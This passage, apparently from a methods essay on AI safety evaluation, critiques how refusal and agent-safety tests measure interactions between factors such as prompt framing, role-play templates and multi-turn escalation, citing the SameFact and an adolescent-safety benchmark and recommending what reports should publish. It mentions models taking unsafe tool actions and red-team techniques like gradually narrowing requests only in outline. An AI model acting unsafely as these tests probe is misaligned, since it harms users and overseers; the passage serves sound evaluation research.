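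Results also varied with wording. The average effect of assertion ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 points across the three wordings, while the interaction ranged only from 16.5 to 22.7. In a separate test with the language Twi, one paraphrase reduced a model's switching rate from 70.8% to 4.2%. A refusal test with one role-play template could be just as unrepresentative as a test with one wording, and adding more requests would not fix that.

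Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, crossed two features of a test for AI agents, which act through software tools. They wrote 300 pairs of situations that differed in one fact, such as whether a policy allowed an upload. They then measured how much more often a model took the action when it was safe than when it was unsafe. One axis was whether the prompt presented the choice as a checkpoint or as a natural continuation of the task. The other was whether the model could only act or stop, or could also choose something else. The interactions were:

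| Model | Interaction |
|---|---|
| Mistral | +28.0 points |
| Gemma | +18.9 |
| MiniMax | +16.1 |
| GLM | +13.4 |
| Qwen | +12.1 |
| DeepSeek | −24.1 |

The average interaction is +10.7 points, but this figure doesn't describe any of the six models and obscures the fact that DeepSeek's interaction has the opposite sign. Offering alternatives reduced DeepSeek's sensitivity to the safety fact by 8.3 points under the checkpoint framing and by 32.4 points under the natural framing. An evaluator therefore needs a complete table for every model and cannot infer one model's interaction from another's.

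Chen and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling matched pairs. Because many pairs shared a template, they also resampled 43 families of templates and repeated the analysis without each family in turn. The differences between models remained. However, their checkpoint framing also told the model that it only had to make a decision and that nothing would follow, so the framing effect is the effect of these instructions together, not of any single phrase.

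A design can cross two axes completely and still be unable to measure their interaction. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined ten kinds of risk with ten ways risk can build up over a conversation. Each of the 100 cells contains only one four-turn conversation, which the researchers ran with 13 open models. A judge scored each conversation from −2 to +2. For every cell, the researchers calculated how much its score differed from the score predicted by its row and column averages. The largest shortfall was 1.6 points, for education decisions combined with a request that the user gradually narrows.

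That conversation may simply have been hard. With one item per cell, the item's difficulty cannot be separated from the interaction. Testing 13 models does not help, because they all faced the same conversation. If the difficulty of individual conversations had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the most extreme of 100 cells would miss its predicted score by about 1.6 points on average, even with no interaction. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that stable estimates of interactions need larger samples, and they use the results only to flag cases for closer study. With several conversations per cell, a tester could compare the variation within cells with the variation between them.

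### What a report should publish

The most useful thing an evaluator can publish is the number of requests, harmful answers, refusals and invalid answers in every cell. Results for individual requests, under anonymous labels if the text is too dangerous to release, would also let readers compare the same request across cells, which gives more precise estimates.

The report should give each interaction contrast with its interval and scale, and say whether the interval accounts for dependence between requests that share a source or template. It should state whether every cell used the same requests, wordings and number of attempts. It should also say when the evaluators chose the combinations, because a pair they picked after seeing a high rate needs confirmation on new requests.

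A measured rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. If none of 100 requests draws a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If none of 1,000 does, it could still be as high as about 0.3%.

The report should list untested combinations and leave their rates blank. It can show the sum of the single effects beside each one as a prediction, if it states the scale and the assumption behind the sum.
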